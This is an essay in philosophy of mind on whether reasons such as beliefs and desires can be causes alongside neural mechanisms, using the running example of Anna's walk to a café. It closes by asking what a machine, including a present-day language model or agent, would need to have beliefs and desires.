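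Hornsby can't answer this question just by repeating that there are two levels, but she would have an easier time with reasons than Miracchi has with perception. If a brain scan suggested that Anna went out for coffee, but everything she said and did suggested that she went to avoid her landlord, we would need some way to connect the scan with wanting coffee. We could get this only from cases in which we already knew what people wanted.

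Rupert also rejects the role Hornsby gives psychologists. He says cognitive science starts with data, such as how long people take to press a button, and looks for the model that best accounts for them, rather than starting with a list of human capacities and looking for the machinery behind them. A capacity has a place in the theory only if the best model requires it. He quotes Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote in 1958 that a theory of problem solving should first of all predict how someone will perform on specified tasks.

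Rupert is right that scientists don't have to take our everyday list of capacities as final, but their data often depend on understanding people as agents. The Stanford students' choices were evidence of what money was worth to them only because the experimenters assumed that the students understood the bets and wanted to win. Rupert points out that experimenters have to count participants, and that this doesn't commit them to a personal level. But they also have to assume that the participants are following the instructions for a reason. I think Rupert should accept this while still denying that such reasons are insulated from the rest of psychology.

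His "mixed" models suit the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right, since a good explanation of a shopper's choice has to include both her reason and the effect of position. Hornsby's second commitment can survive this if we read it narrowly. We could not learn what the shopper was trying to do from any discovery about the effect of position. But she may have had no reason for thinking that pair was the best, when all four were identical, and then only the psychologist can explain why she thought so.

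## Whether explanation by mechanism can replace explanation by reasons

When psychologists discover that shoppers favour the stockings on the right, we may have to reject the reason a shopper gave for her choice. Suppose neuroscientists could explain Anna's walk to the café far more fully than the psychologists can explain the shopper's choice. They have recorded every nerve cell in her body since she looked at the clock. They can work out each contraction of her leg muscles from the state of her brain at eleven and the light, sound and rain that reached her afterwards, without mentioning coffee.

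Someone might deny that Anna went because she wanted coffee, on the grounds that nobody ever really wants or believes anything. Someone else might accept that she wanted coffee but deny that this had any effect, because her nerve cells alone caused her movements. A third person might say that the neuroscientists had discovered what her wanting coffee was. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but they conflict. If the third is right, then she did want coffee, which contradicts the first, and if her wanting it moved her legs, then it had an effect, which contradicts the second.

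### Could beliefs go the way of alchemy?

Eliminativists about beliefs and desires think that these belong to a false theory, which a mature science will drop. The best-known case against beliefs is Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* mentions Holbach, who took a similar view of freedom in 1770, denying that anything in human psychology corresponds to our ordinary idea of it.

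Churchland calls our everyday way of explaining people "folk psychology". He argues that it is an empirical theory with laws of its own, though we rarely state them, and he compares these laws with those of physics:

- If *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.
- If *x* believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then *x* believes that *q*, barring confusion, distraction and so on.

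We replace *p* and *q* with sentences, such as "It is Monday" and "The café is shut", and rely on logic, just as we replace *m* and *f* with numbers and rely on arithmetic. Churchland thinks this also explains how we know that Anna has a mind. On this view, we accept that hypothesis because it accounts for her behaviour better than its competitors do.

Churchland treats explanation by beliefs and desires as a theory, and thinks it is probably false. We can't use it to explain sleep, mental illness, memory or how anyone catches a ball on the run. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, but now explain almost nothing except the higher animals this way. Even there, he says, we explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. He also sees no prospect of connecting beliefs and desires with what we know from physics, chemistry and biology.

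Churchland's complaint that folk psychology can't explain sleep seems misplaced. When we say that Anna went out for coffee, we aren't offering part of a theory of sleep, and nobody rejects geology because it can't explain rainbows. His objection about learning is harder to set aside. He asks how infants learn to acquire and store beliefs in the first place, if that is how we learn. But even if folk psychology can't explain how Anna came to have beliefs, it doesn't follow that she has none.

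Churchland also exaggerates how little folk psychology has progressed since Sophocles. Ramsey showed how to measure the strength of a belief, and Tversky and Kahneman designed a question about Linda that most people would get wrong. Churchland might credit this work to scientific psychology instead, but it relies on the concepts that he expects science to drop.

Folk psychology also lets us predict a good deal. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor imagines that a stranger phones to invite him to lecture, and he agrees to arrive on a particular flight. From this short call, the stranger can predict which airport Fodor will be in the following week and at what time, which no neuroscientist could do by examining his brain.

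Churchland answers that alchemists had some success too. They explained why metals shine and melt by a spirit in them called mercury, and they could control some of these changes. He thinks they owed this control to skills that apprentices learned from their masters, and that the theory contributed little. He then imagines a late alchemist who gives up the spirits but insists that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, a disposition to shine, to melt when heated and so on. No discovery about atoms could refute this alchemist. Churchland suspects functionalists of protecting the idea of belief from refutation in the same way.

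This is a fair warning against thinking that beliefs are safe merely because we can define them by what they do. But our success in predicting what Anna does doesn't look like the alchemists' success with metals. If we tell her that the café has moved to Mill Lane, we can predict that she will turn left at the church, though she has never gone that way before. Knowing her habits wouldn't help, so we have to rely on what we told her and on her believing it.

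Other philosophers deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. According to van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, Churchland argues validly but from the false premise that it is one. Some say that folk psychology describes how Anna ought to think as well as how she does think, so a description of her nerve cells couldn't replace it. Churchland replies that we rely on arithmetic when we apply the gas law, but nobody takes the law to describe how gases *ought* to behave. He thinks norms are involved only because we happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes. One pattern we don't value is that people who want something with all their heart are usually shattered to learn that they can't have it.

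Davidson gives a reason to think that norms matter more than this. In *Problems in the Explanation of Action*, he imagines monkeys that cry out at danger and respond to one another's cries as they would to danger. Sometimes a monkey cries out when nothing is there. If we describe only the stimulus and the response, nothing in the description counts as the monkey's mistake, because the monkey has simply responded to something that usually accompanies danger. The neuroscientists' account of Anna has the same gap. If the café is shut, they can explain how she ended up at a locked door, but they can't say what she was wrong about.

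So an eliminativist has to give up more than a theory about the causes of behaviour. But a concept can be governed by norms and still apply to nothing. People once argued about who was a witch, by standards that they could apply well or badly, though there were no witches. We have better grounds for thinking that Anna has beliefs, because where she goes depends so much on what we tell her. If that stopped being true, we would have a much stronger case for eliminating beliefs than any failure to explain sleep provides.

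### Networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if certain connectionist hypotheses about the mind are right, we will have to give up the idea that people have beliefs. They base their case on how the brain might store information. In a connectionist network, simple units send signals to one another through connections of different strengths, and the network learns as these strengths change.

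Their argument assumes that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", which *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains as the claim that beliefs and other attitudes are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states with a causal role. If beliefs are functionally discrete, Anna can gain or lose one without much change to the others, and one can lead her to act while another has no effect. We seem to assume this when we say that she went out to get coffee and not to avoid her landlord.

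Ramsey and his colleagues trained a network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four middle units and one output unit, so the same few connections had to store all the answers. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. Many of its connections differed in strength from those in the first, and the researchers found nothing common to both networks that they could identify as the belief that dogs have fur. They conclude that if Anna's brain stores information this way, it contains nothing we could call her belief that the café is open.

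But her beliefs might have separate effects without being stored separately. However thoroughly Anna's brain mixes the traces of her two reasons, we could still separate their effects by seeing what she does when only one applies. We would worry more if we could never change one of her beliefs on its own. If hearing that the landlord had cancelled also made her unsure what cafés sell and whether dogs have fur, it would be hard to go on explaining her actions by particular beliefs.

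### Two explanations of one walk

A person's beliefs and desires might have no effect on what they do. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm raised this possibility in "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968), with the example of a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat back from a roof. Malcolm argued that if events in the man's nervous system were enough to produce every movement, he would have moved in the same way whether or not he wanted his hat. His desire for the hat would then not explain why he climbed.

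Malcolm accepted that such a mechanism was conceivable, but thought nobody could consistently assert that it explained all human movement. He argued that people assert things for a purpose, and that if the mechanism explained everything, nobody would do anything for a purpose. Churchland answers a similar objection by imagining someone who believes that living things contain a vital spirit. This person argues that if there were no such spirit, anyone who denied it would be dead and so unable to deny anything. He assumes that life requires the spirit. Malcolm's argument has the same fault if a neural explanation and an explanation by purposes can both be true.

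Kim tried to say why they might not be. He took up Malcolm's argument in "Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion" (1989). Applied to Anna, his case against Davidson goes roughly like this:

1. Events in Anna's nervous system were sufficient for every movement she made on her walk, so her movements have a complete neural explanation.
2. Nothing has two complete explanations that are independent of each other, unless it has two separate sufficient causes, as when two gunmen hit a man at the same moment.
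3. Anna's walk wasn't like that.
4. So her wanting coffee explains her movements only if this explanation depends on the neural one.
5. It depends on the neural one only if wanting coffee is the same property as some neural property, or strict laws connect the two.
6. On Davidson's view, neither of these is true.
7. So, on Davidson's view, her wanting coffee doesn't explain her movements.

Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, because the physical cause seems to exclude the mental one. Kim thought that anyone who still counts Anna's wants as causes should reduce them to something physical. He didn't conclude that her wants cause nothing.

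*Is There a Problem with Mental Causation* points out that we can accept that most properties of a cause are irrelevant to its effect without accepting that mental properties are among them. Kim also needs an exclusion principle and has to show that it applies to mental properties. His principle is plausible for the gunmen, but it is harder to apply when one explanation depends on the other, as the fifth premise shows.

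Hilary Putnam gave the example of a square peg that won't go through a round hole. We can explain this by the peg's shape and rigidity, or by tracing the path of every molecule. The peg's shape and rigidity depend on its molecules, but countless other arrangements of molecules would have made it just as square and rigid. Perhaps Anna's wanting coffee depends on her brain in the same way, without being identical to any one arrangement of her neurons. Kim could reply that we can work out the peg's shape from the positions of its molecules, but nobody knows how to work out what Anna wants from the state of her neurons. That is a real difference, but it may only show how little we know about brains.

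### The charge that reasons are idle

Davidson can answer part of the exclusion argument. He holds that Anna's remembering that the café is open *is* an event in her brain, so the two are not rival causes of her legs moving. But his critics asked which of the event's properties mattered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* therefore separates the efficacy of events from the relevance of their properties.

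Ted Honderich made the charge in 1982 using the example of green fruit on a scale. The fruit moves the pointer because of its weight, not its colour. Honderich argued that a property is relevant to what an event causes only if it figures in a strict law. On Davidson's view, the property of being a memory of the café's opening hours never figures in such a law, so it seems to matter no more to Anna's walk than the fruit's colour matters to the pointer.

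The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that relevance depends on which effect is in question. The colour doesn't move the pointer, but it may catch a customer's eye. Something can also be necessary for an effect without explaining it. Nobody can talk without having been born, but being born doesn't explain why people can talk. Similarly, an event may need physical properties to cause anything, even if they don't explain everything it causes.

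Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that events, not properties, cause things. As *The Properties of Singular Causation* recounts, he compared describing an event with naming it. The American invasion of Panama would have had the same consequences if nobody had named it "Operation Just Cause". Likewise, Anna's remembering has the same effects whether we call it a memory or a brain event.

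The comparison doesn't remove the worry. We give an invasion its name, but Anna wanted coffee whatever anyone called it, and we can still ask whether she would have gone out if she hadn't wanted it. Davidson seems to have recognised this, because he also argued that mental properties make a difference. Since the mental depends on the physical, he said, a mental difference between two events comes with a physical difference, which can affect what they cause.

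The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gets the order of explanation wrong. If Anna had wanted tea, her brain would have been different, but the difference in her brain would explain the difference in what she wanted. Critics also doubt that Davidson can claim that the mental depends on the physical in this way. If the dependence is weak, he hasn't explained how it works, and if it is strong, it seems to imply the strict laws that he rejects. McLaughlin (2015) argues that this dilemma, usually credited to Kim, is false, but he raises a related one that he thinks defenders of anomalous monism have yet to answer.

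Davidson also replied to Kim that the two explanations answer different questions. The neuroscientists explain why Anna's legs moved as they did, but we want to know why she went to get coffee, and we can make sense of that only by mentioning her reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who waves to greet a friend. We can explain why her hand went up and down without explaining why she waved.

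Davidson's reply helps with waving and with trips to the café. But Anna's decision to take a sip also explains why the cup moved to her lips, and the cup's movement isn't an action. A blow to the head may explain a thought without giving anyone a reason to think it. So mental and physical things can explain one another even when the explanation doesn't make an action reasonable, and his reply doesn't account for how they do.

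### What makes the difference

James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, starts from how we find causes by experiment. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. To intervene on Anna's desire for coffee, we would have to change it without affecting her walk in any other way. For example, a neighbour could bring her a flask of coffee at ten to eleven. If she then stayed at home, we would have some evidence that the desire affects whether she walks. We would not have that evidence if the neighbour had also blocked the door, because the blocked door could have kept her at home.

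Christian List and Peter Menzies used a similar idea against Kim in "Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle" (2009). In simplified form, they say that X makes the difference to Y if two things are true in circumstances close to the actual ones:

1. If X is present, so is Y.
2. If X is absent, so is Y.

Suppose Anna's brain was in state N1. It could easily have been in N2, in which one nerve cell fires a thousandth of a second later. A larger change would have put it in N3.

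| State of Anna's brain | Does she want coffee? | Does she go to the café? | Which foot does she start with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (the actual state) | Yes | Yes | Left |
| N2 | Yes | Yes | Right |
| N3 | No | No | Neither |

Wanting coffee passes both tests for going to the café. Anna goes when she wants coffee, as she does in brain states N1 and N2, and stays at home when she doesn't, as in N3. N1 passes the first test but fails the second, because without it she would most likely have been in N2 and gone anyway. So her desire, rather than the exact state of her brain, made the difference to her going.

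If we ask instead why she started with her left foot, N1 made the difference rather than her desire, because in N2 she would have wanted coffee just as much but started with her right foot.

List and Menzies can accept that N1 was sufficient for the walk. They deny that a sufficient physical cause always excludes a mental one, and in cases like Anna's they think the mental cause excludes the physical one. Their approach also gives an answer to Malcolm. The man on the ladder would not have moved in the same way if he hadn't wanted his hat, because his brain would have been in a different state.

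This verdict depends on facts about the brain. If any change to N1 would have ended Anna's desire for coffee, N1 would have passed both tests as well. Some of Woodward's evidence comes from recordings of monkeys' brains. Researchers could tell from the activity of a group of neurons which target a monkey meant to reach for, although many different firing patterns went with the same target. If people are similar, the details of our firing patterns will often make no difference to where we go.

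Michael Baumgartner, a philosopher of science, objected that nobody can intervene on Anna's desire alone, because whatever changes it also changes her brain. Woodward answers that the experiment is still valid, because the change in her brain is part of changing her desire, whereas a blocked door would be a separate influence on her walk. This seems reasonable, though it assumes we already know which changes in her brain are part of the change in her desire.

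Kim would say that he was asking about causes that produce their effects, as one billiard ball sets another moving. On his view, only these are real causes, and making a difference isn't enough. But this standard excludes many ordinary causes. A gardener may kill a plant by forgetting to water it, although the forgetting doesn't physically act on the plant.

A better objection from the reductionist is that being in either N1 or N2 is also a condition of Anna's brain, and passes every test that her desire passes. Neuroscientists might even find a simple description that fits both states. They would first have to learn from what she said and did that N1 and N2 belonged together and N3 didn't, but they might then be able to recognise her desire from a scan. If so, we would have learned something about what her wanting coffee was, and she would still have gone out because she wanted coffee.

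### A science of belief and desire

Reducing psychology to brain science would require us to define beliefs and desires in physical terms, or to connect them with brain states by precise laws. Fodor thought psychology could be a science without being reduced in this way. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with coins, cheques and strings of beads, which have nothing interesting in common physically, so we couldn't replace Gresham's law with a law of physics. Gresham's law also has exceptions, as do the laws of geology, and we don't reject economics or geology for that reason.

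Fodor also used laws with exceptions to answer the charge that mental properties make no causal difference to behaviour. Other things being equal, people who want coffee and think they can easily get it will go and get it. If this is a law, he argued, then wanting coffee is relevant to what people do, even though the law doesn't describe how the brain makes it true.

Davidson accepts that there are such laws and agrees that psychology can't be reduced to physics. He and Fodor disagree about what kind of belief a science needs. In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995), Davidson says that Fodor and Chomsky want a kind that depends only on what is under a person's skin. He compares ordinary beliefs with sunburn. Two patches of skin could be in exactly the same condition, but if the sun had caused it in only one, only that one would be sunburned.

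Suppose Anna has a double in another town, with a body exactly like hers. Both set off for a café, but Anna is thinking about the café on her street and her double about a different one. Fodor would look for a belief that they share. Davidson points out that we describe actions by their causes too. If he writes a cheque to pay a bill, his wanting to pay it is part of what makes his action *paying the bill*. So to explain why Anna went to *that* café, her belief about that café is the right one to mention. A physiologist who wanted to explain only how her legs moved could ignore the difference between Anna and her double.

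Davidson didn't conclude that psychology can't be scientific. He was more hopeful than Ryle, who thought we already knew why a farmer had brought his pigs home unsold, because prices were lower than he had expected. Davidson's first example of success was the work of Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century physicist who turned to psychology. Fechner proposed that the felt intensity *S* of a stimulus depends on its physical intensity *I*, with a constant *k* for each sense:

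*S* = *k* log *I*

Raising the intensity from 10 to 100 units should feel like the same increase as raising it from 100 to 1,000, and it roughly does. Davidson was more surprised that people can tune a note to what sounds like the midpoint between two others. Different listeners choose much the same pitch, and their choices are consistent enough for us to measure the felt distances between notes without measuring any vibrations.

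These examples concern sensations. For beliefs and desires, Davidson relies on his theory of preferences among sentences. He doesn't think its holism makes it unscientific, since all measurement is holistic. It also isn't a special problem that what we believe depends on our history, since volcanologists and biologists also classify things partly by their causes.

Davidson finds norms more troublesome. The formal part of his theory is as exact as anything in physics, but an interpreter has to apply it by her own standards. In interpretation, as he puts it, "there is a brain at each end". Two physicists who disagree about a number can check it together, but an interpreter who asks other people whether her standards are correct has to rely on those standards to understand their answers.

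Davidson never claimed that linguists or children learn a language in the way his theory suggests, though Fodor and Chomsky complained that they do not. Chomsky wants to know which mechanisms give us language, whereas Davidson wants to know what makes our thoughts and words intelligible to others. He says that even if we were all born speaking Polish, we could still ask how we understand one another. He concludes that his theory "is not in competition with any natural science".

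This answers the complaint, but it also limits what Davidson can explain. He admits that his formal theory assumes perfect logic and leaves no room for irrationality. It also doesn't describe how people revise their beliefs when they learn something new. To explain why people misjudge Linda, a psychologist will need another theory, and Davidson's paper doesn't rule out the kind Fodor hoped for.

### How the levels connect

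If the two explanations of Anna's walk were entirely separate, it would be a remarkable coincidence that her nerves and muscles took her where she had reason to go. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez uses the term "interface problem" for the task of relating everyday explanations to those of the brain sciences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes several approaches to it.

One way to explain behaviour by mechanism is Dennett's method of dividing an ability into simpler ones. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided short-term "working" memory into a part that rehearses sounds, a part that deals with images and positions, and a part that coordinates the two. Suppose Anna has promised to bring back a friend's complicated order and repeats it to herself on the way. If someone reads numbers aloud beside her, she may forget the order. We could explain this by the limits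 of the part that rehearses sounds. But to explain why she was repeating the order, we need to know about her promise.

Fodor and others think that the brain rearranges symbols as a computer program would. The steps in Anna's brain would then match the steps in her reasoning. A third possibility is that her reasoning is a large-scale pattern in the activity of her neurons, with no symbols or simpler abilities in between. Each proposal could be true of some abilities and false of others.

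Neil Campbell, who defends a version of anomalous monism, thinks we should not expect a connection of this sort for reasons. He accepts that Anna's reasons cause her to go, but denies that mentioning them gives a *causal* explanation. He says we can causally explain a catastrophe by citing a hurricane because we roughly understand the physical processes in hurricanes. If Davidson is right about strict laws, we can't have a similar understanding of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a rough connection would be enough, since our explanation of the hurricane isn't exact either.

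We already know many rough connections between body and mind. Caffeine makes people more alert, fatigue makes them miss inferences, and injuries to certain parts of the brain affect memory. Rupert would put all this in one model with Anna's beliefs. Someone who agrees with Hornsby can use that model too, while denying that it will ever translate reasons into neural terms. Stueber defends the autonomy of reason explanations by arguing that empathy is central to how we understand other minds. This may explain why no amount of neural detail would give us Anna's point of view, but we can still ask what in her brain enables her to have one.

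### When to drop the reason

Some people who take the sleeping pill zolpidem get out of bed and walk, cook or even drive without being fully awake. Suppose Anna takes one and walks to the café at three in the morning. She takes her usual route, and if it were eleven in the morning, we would say that she wanted coffee. But she walks past a notice saying that the café is shut, doesn't react when we tell her so, and stands at the door until someone leads her home. We should drop the explanation by reasons in this case, because nothing she believes about the café seems to affect what she does.

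A drug can also affect someone's actions by giving him a desire. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease give a few patients a strong urge to gamble. A patient with this urge may study the odds, choose his bets and hide his losses from his family. The drug explains why he wants to gamble, and may make us blame him less. But he still bets on a particular horse because he wants to win and thinks it is fast, and he won't bet on it if he hears that it is lame.

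Brain injuries can leave us less certain whether to explain behaviour by reasons or by mechanism. In the 1980s the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used whatever he put in front of them. A patient might put on a pair of glasses and then a second pair on top of them. When Lhermitte asked why, patients said they had thought he wanted them to use the objects. This could be true, since people often try to do what a doctor seems to expect. We could test it by telling the patient that nobody wants him to touch the glasses. If he understands this and still puts them on, the injury is the better explanation of his behaviour.

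Neuroscientists could in principle give a complete neural account of the sleepwalker, the gambler and Anna on her ordinary walk at eleven, so having such an account can't be why we give up an explanation by reasons. We give it up when the behaviour no longer depends in the right way on what the person believes and wants. A brain scan can help to show this, but so can the person's response to a notice on a door.

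The main positions differ over what a complete neural account would leave unexplained, and over the evidence that would count against them:

| Position | What a neural mechanism explains | What it leaves over | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism (Churchland) | Everything there is to explain about Anna's behaviour | Nothing, since there are no beliefs or desires | Beliefs and desires keep a place in the best science of behaviour |
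| Reduction (Kim) | Her movements, and her wanting coffee once we have reduced it to something physical | Nothing that has effects of its own | Wanting coffee makes a difference although nobody could reduce it, even with full knowledge of the brain |
| Anomalous monism (Davidson) | Every event in her walk, under a physical description | Why her going was reasonable from her point of view | Strict laws connect brain states with beliefs, or an event has no physical description |
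| Difference-making (Woodward, List and Menzies) | The details of her movements, such as which foot she starts with | What her going to the café depends on, when many brain states would have had the same result | Small changes in the brain usually change what people do, even when they want and believe the same things |
| A science with hedged laws (Fodor) | How the brain carries out the steps of her reasoning | General patterns in belief and desire that physically different brains can share | No reliable patterns survive once we leave a person's surroundings out of her beliefs |
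| Autonomy (Hornsby) | What enables her to act for reasons | Why she acted | A theory of the brain that doesn't mention her reasons lets us see the point of her going |

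## What a machine would need in order to have reasons

One wet morning, Anna asks a chatbot whether the café is open before she walks there. It replies that the café is open until six. If a neighbour had told her this, we could explain his answer by saying that he thought the café was open and wanted to save her a wasted walk. It is less clear whether we can explain the chatbot's answer in this way, or whether the chatbot only behaves as if it believed something and wanted to help.

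Davidson wrote two papers about thinking machines in 1990. In *Turing's Test*, he asks whether a typed conversation could show that a machine thinks. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he asks what we would have to add to a computer for it to have thoughts, and what we could take away from a person without taking away her thoughts. He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have beliefs and act on them. People are physical objects, so someone might build an object exactly like a person.

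According to Davidson, a person's origin and materials make no difference to whether they can think. If he learned that his best friend had hatched from an egg, he would probably still believe that the friend could think. If the friend turned out to be made of silicon, Davidson would change his mind only about what people can be made of. Size and shape matter indirectly, because we couldn't interpret something whose body kept it from showing us what it felt or intended.

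### Why typed conversation can't settle the matter

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both hidden from him, and has to decide which is the woman. The woman tries to help him, while the computer runs a program designed to mislead him. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that language models can now reliably pass short, controlled tests of this kind.

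Davidson thinks a machine could pass the Turing test without thinking. In his version of the test, there is no woman, and the interrogator only has to decide whether a single hidden object is thinking. If the object gives sensible answers in good English, somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for them. But that knowledge may be the programmer's, who knows what cafés are and has given the machine only rules for putting the word "café" next to other words.

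Davidson objects that Turing's test gives the interrogator too little outward evidence, whereas some critics accused Turing of behaviourism for allowing only outward evidence. When Anna assents to a sentence whenever the coffee is ready, a radical interpreter can see both Anna and the coffee. Someone reading typed answers can't see how the machine's words depend on anything in the world. Davidson would therefore let the interpreter see the machine and watch it respond to things that both of them can perceive.

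Even this might not be enough, because Davidson thinks meaning also depends on the past. In an example he borrows from Putnam, someone has met only "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but aren't, and has learned to call them "dogs". When she first sees a real dog and says "That's a dog", she is mistaken, because her word applies to cogs. Now suppose a computer has a camera and a program that makes it print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, but it has never encountered a dog. Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything. We can usually assume that a person learned her words in the ordinary way, but we would have to find out how a machine acquired its words, or watch it for long enough to see it learn.

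### Wanting to win at chess

Anna could predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wanted to win, but Davidson thinks it is a metaphor to say that the computer wants anything. To want to win at chess, one needs a general idea of winning, and so some understanding of rules and of activities that people pursue for their own sake. One also needs other desires. Ordinary desires compete with one another, change with experience and fade when they are repeatedly frustrated. If Anna loses every night for a month, she may give up chess and take up gardening. A chess program has no competing desires, and it will play its thousandth game just as it played its first.

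Davidson makes the same point about belief with the example of a computer that lists Alitalia Flight 19 as leaving Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. We can learn this from the computer, but the computer doesn't know it, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Programmers could add these facts, and Davidson allows that a machine with enough of them might have beliefs, but he would say that until then it only contains the information.

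### Why the program doesn't tell us

We cannot tell what a machine thinks from its program alone, because a program describes symbols only by their form. It determines which symbols the machine will produce in response to others, but does not specify what any of them stand for.

Davidson compares this to lying in bed counting sheep, with a few goats among them. He is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can number the animals and list the goats as 3, 9, 10 and 11. The list doesn't help him classify the thirteenth animal, and he can't use it to say that goats have horns. Similarly, someone who knew only the program could identify each of the machine's sentences but couldn't sort them into true and false.

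This argument shows that we can't learn what a machine thinks from its program alone. Studying the machine's insides may still help, because we can compare what happens there with what happens around it.

### The copy from the swamp

Davidson's most famous example tests the idea that thought needs a history. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson, called Swampman. It seems to remember his life, greets his friends and speaks what sounds like English. Davidson says that it has no thoughts, because it has never learned anything from the world and so its words have no connection with the things they seem to be about. Its strange origin alone would not rule out thought.

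Suppose the swamp produces a copy of Anna at eleven one morning. The copy walks to the café and asks for a coffee. Davidson is surely right that she can't remember last Tuesday's coffee, since she didn't exist on Tuesday. It is also hard to say that she set out for this café rather than an identical one in another town, because she had no previous contact with either.

It is much harder to accept that she has no beliefs or desires. If we tell her that the café has moved to Mill Lane, she turns left at the church, just as Anna would. An interpreter who watched her could easily make sense of her. Davidson could reply that the interpreter doesn't know about the log, but learning about it wouldn't help the interpreter explain or predict anything she did. After a few weeks of drinking coffee and talking to the neighbours, she would have a history, and Davidson could grant her thoughts about coffee,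 even though she might behave just as she did on the first morning.

The best argument for requiring a history is that it helps explain how a state can be in error. Suppose a state of a frog's nervous system usually occurs when a fly passes, but sometimes when a bee does. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, we need to know what the state is supposed to respond to. Otherwise we could say that it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers answer by appealing to evolution or learning, which may have selected the state because it helped frogs deal with flies.

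The copy of Anna has no such history, but we can still tell when she is wrong. If the café is locked, she tries the handle twice, looks surprised and asks next door what time it opens. This behaviour gives us good reason to say that she thought it was open. So a history seems to help determine which café someone is thinking about, without being necessary for thought.

### Davidson's conditions and present systems

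A language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent built on a language model uses it to plan and carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and adjusts the plan based on the results.

**Many connected beliefs.** Current models have largely filled the gaps that Davidson found in the flight computer. They can explain what a flight is, say where Turin is and work out what day it will be in a week. But their answers must also fit together. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) note that a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, and they consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. People are also sensitive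 to wording, as the Linda experiments showed, so some instability is compatible with having beliefs. Current models have the breadth that Davidson asked for, but it is disputed whether they are coherent enough.

**Many connected desires.** Coding agents can divide a large job into smaller ones, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. We might naturally say that such an agent wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein object that its goals come from the user's instructions. This objection can't be decisive, because Anna's goal also comes from someone else when she fetches a friend's coffee. But Anna has other desires to weigh against the errand, such as staying dry and getting home by noon. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that a system must acquire a coherent set of goals through learning to have desires,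 and most agents built on language models don't. Training does make models tend towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, and these tendencies can conflict with what a user asks for. Whether they are desires is disputed, but present agents fairly clearly lack the range of competing desires that Davidson had in mind.

**A world shared with the interpreter.** If Anna's chatbot has no camera and can't look anything up, she is in much the same position as Turing's interrogator. But many current models can take in images as well as text, and some control robots. Google's PaLM-E, an early example from 2023, could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up when asked, and Google's newer Gemini Robotics models are similar. A coding agent shares a smaller world with its user, since both can open the same file and see that the same test has failed. These systems partly meet the condition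 of a shared world, because we can see how their words depend on things that we can also examine. Davidson thought a thinking machine would also have to resemble a person physically in important ways, but he didn't say clearly how closely.

**A history of learning from that world.** Models learn about cafés largely from the writing of people who have been to them. This connection to cafés is causal but indirect, and Davidson thought that understanding a language required many connections between words and experience. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that further training can help supply what is missing. When people reward a model for factually accurate answers, training preserves the internal states that help it get facts about the world right, so tracking those facts becomes part of the states' function. If they are right, a model could have states about cafés without a camera,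 and adding a camera wouldn't be enough by itself. Philosophers still dispute whether this kind of training is the right sort of history.

A model must also be able to go on learning. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we can't have beliefs unless we can change them in response to evidence, but training usually ends before people start using a model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. If Anna tells the chatbot that the café has closed down, it can take this into account in its later answers. They say that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, but some assistants now save notes and consult them later. This doesn't retrain the model, though people with poor memories rely on notes too.

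### Whether these systems have beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a system has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, or arise through some process of selection.

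Millière and Buckner discuss a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they changed the activity that corresponded to a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that a model trained on text can represent something other than text. The experiment also fits Davidson's view of programs, because the researchers had to compare the activity with real boards to find out what it represented. But Othello is a very small domain with strict rules, and Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that the model used separate, sometimes conflicting shortcuts.

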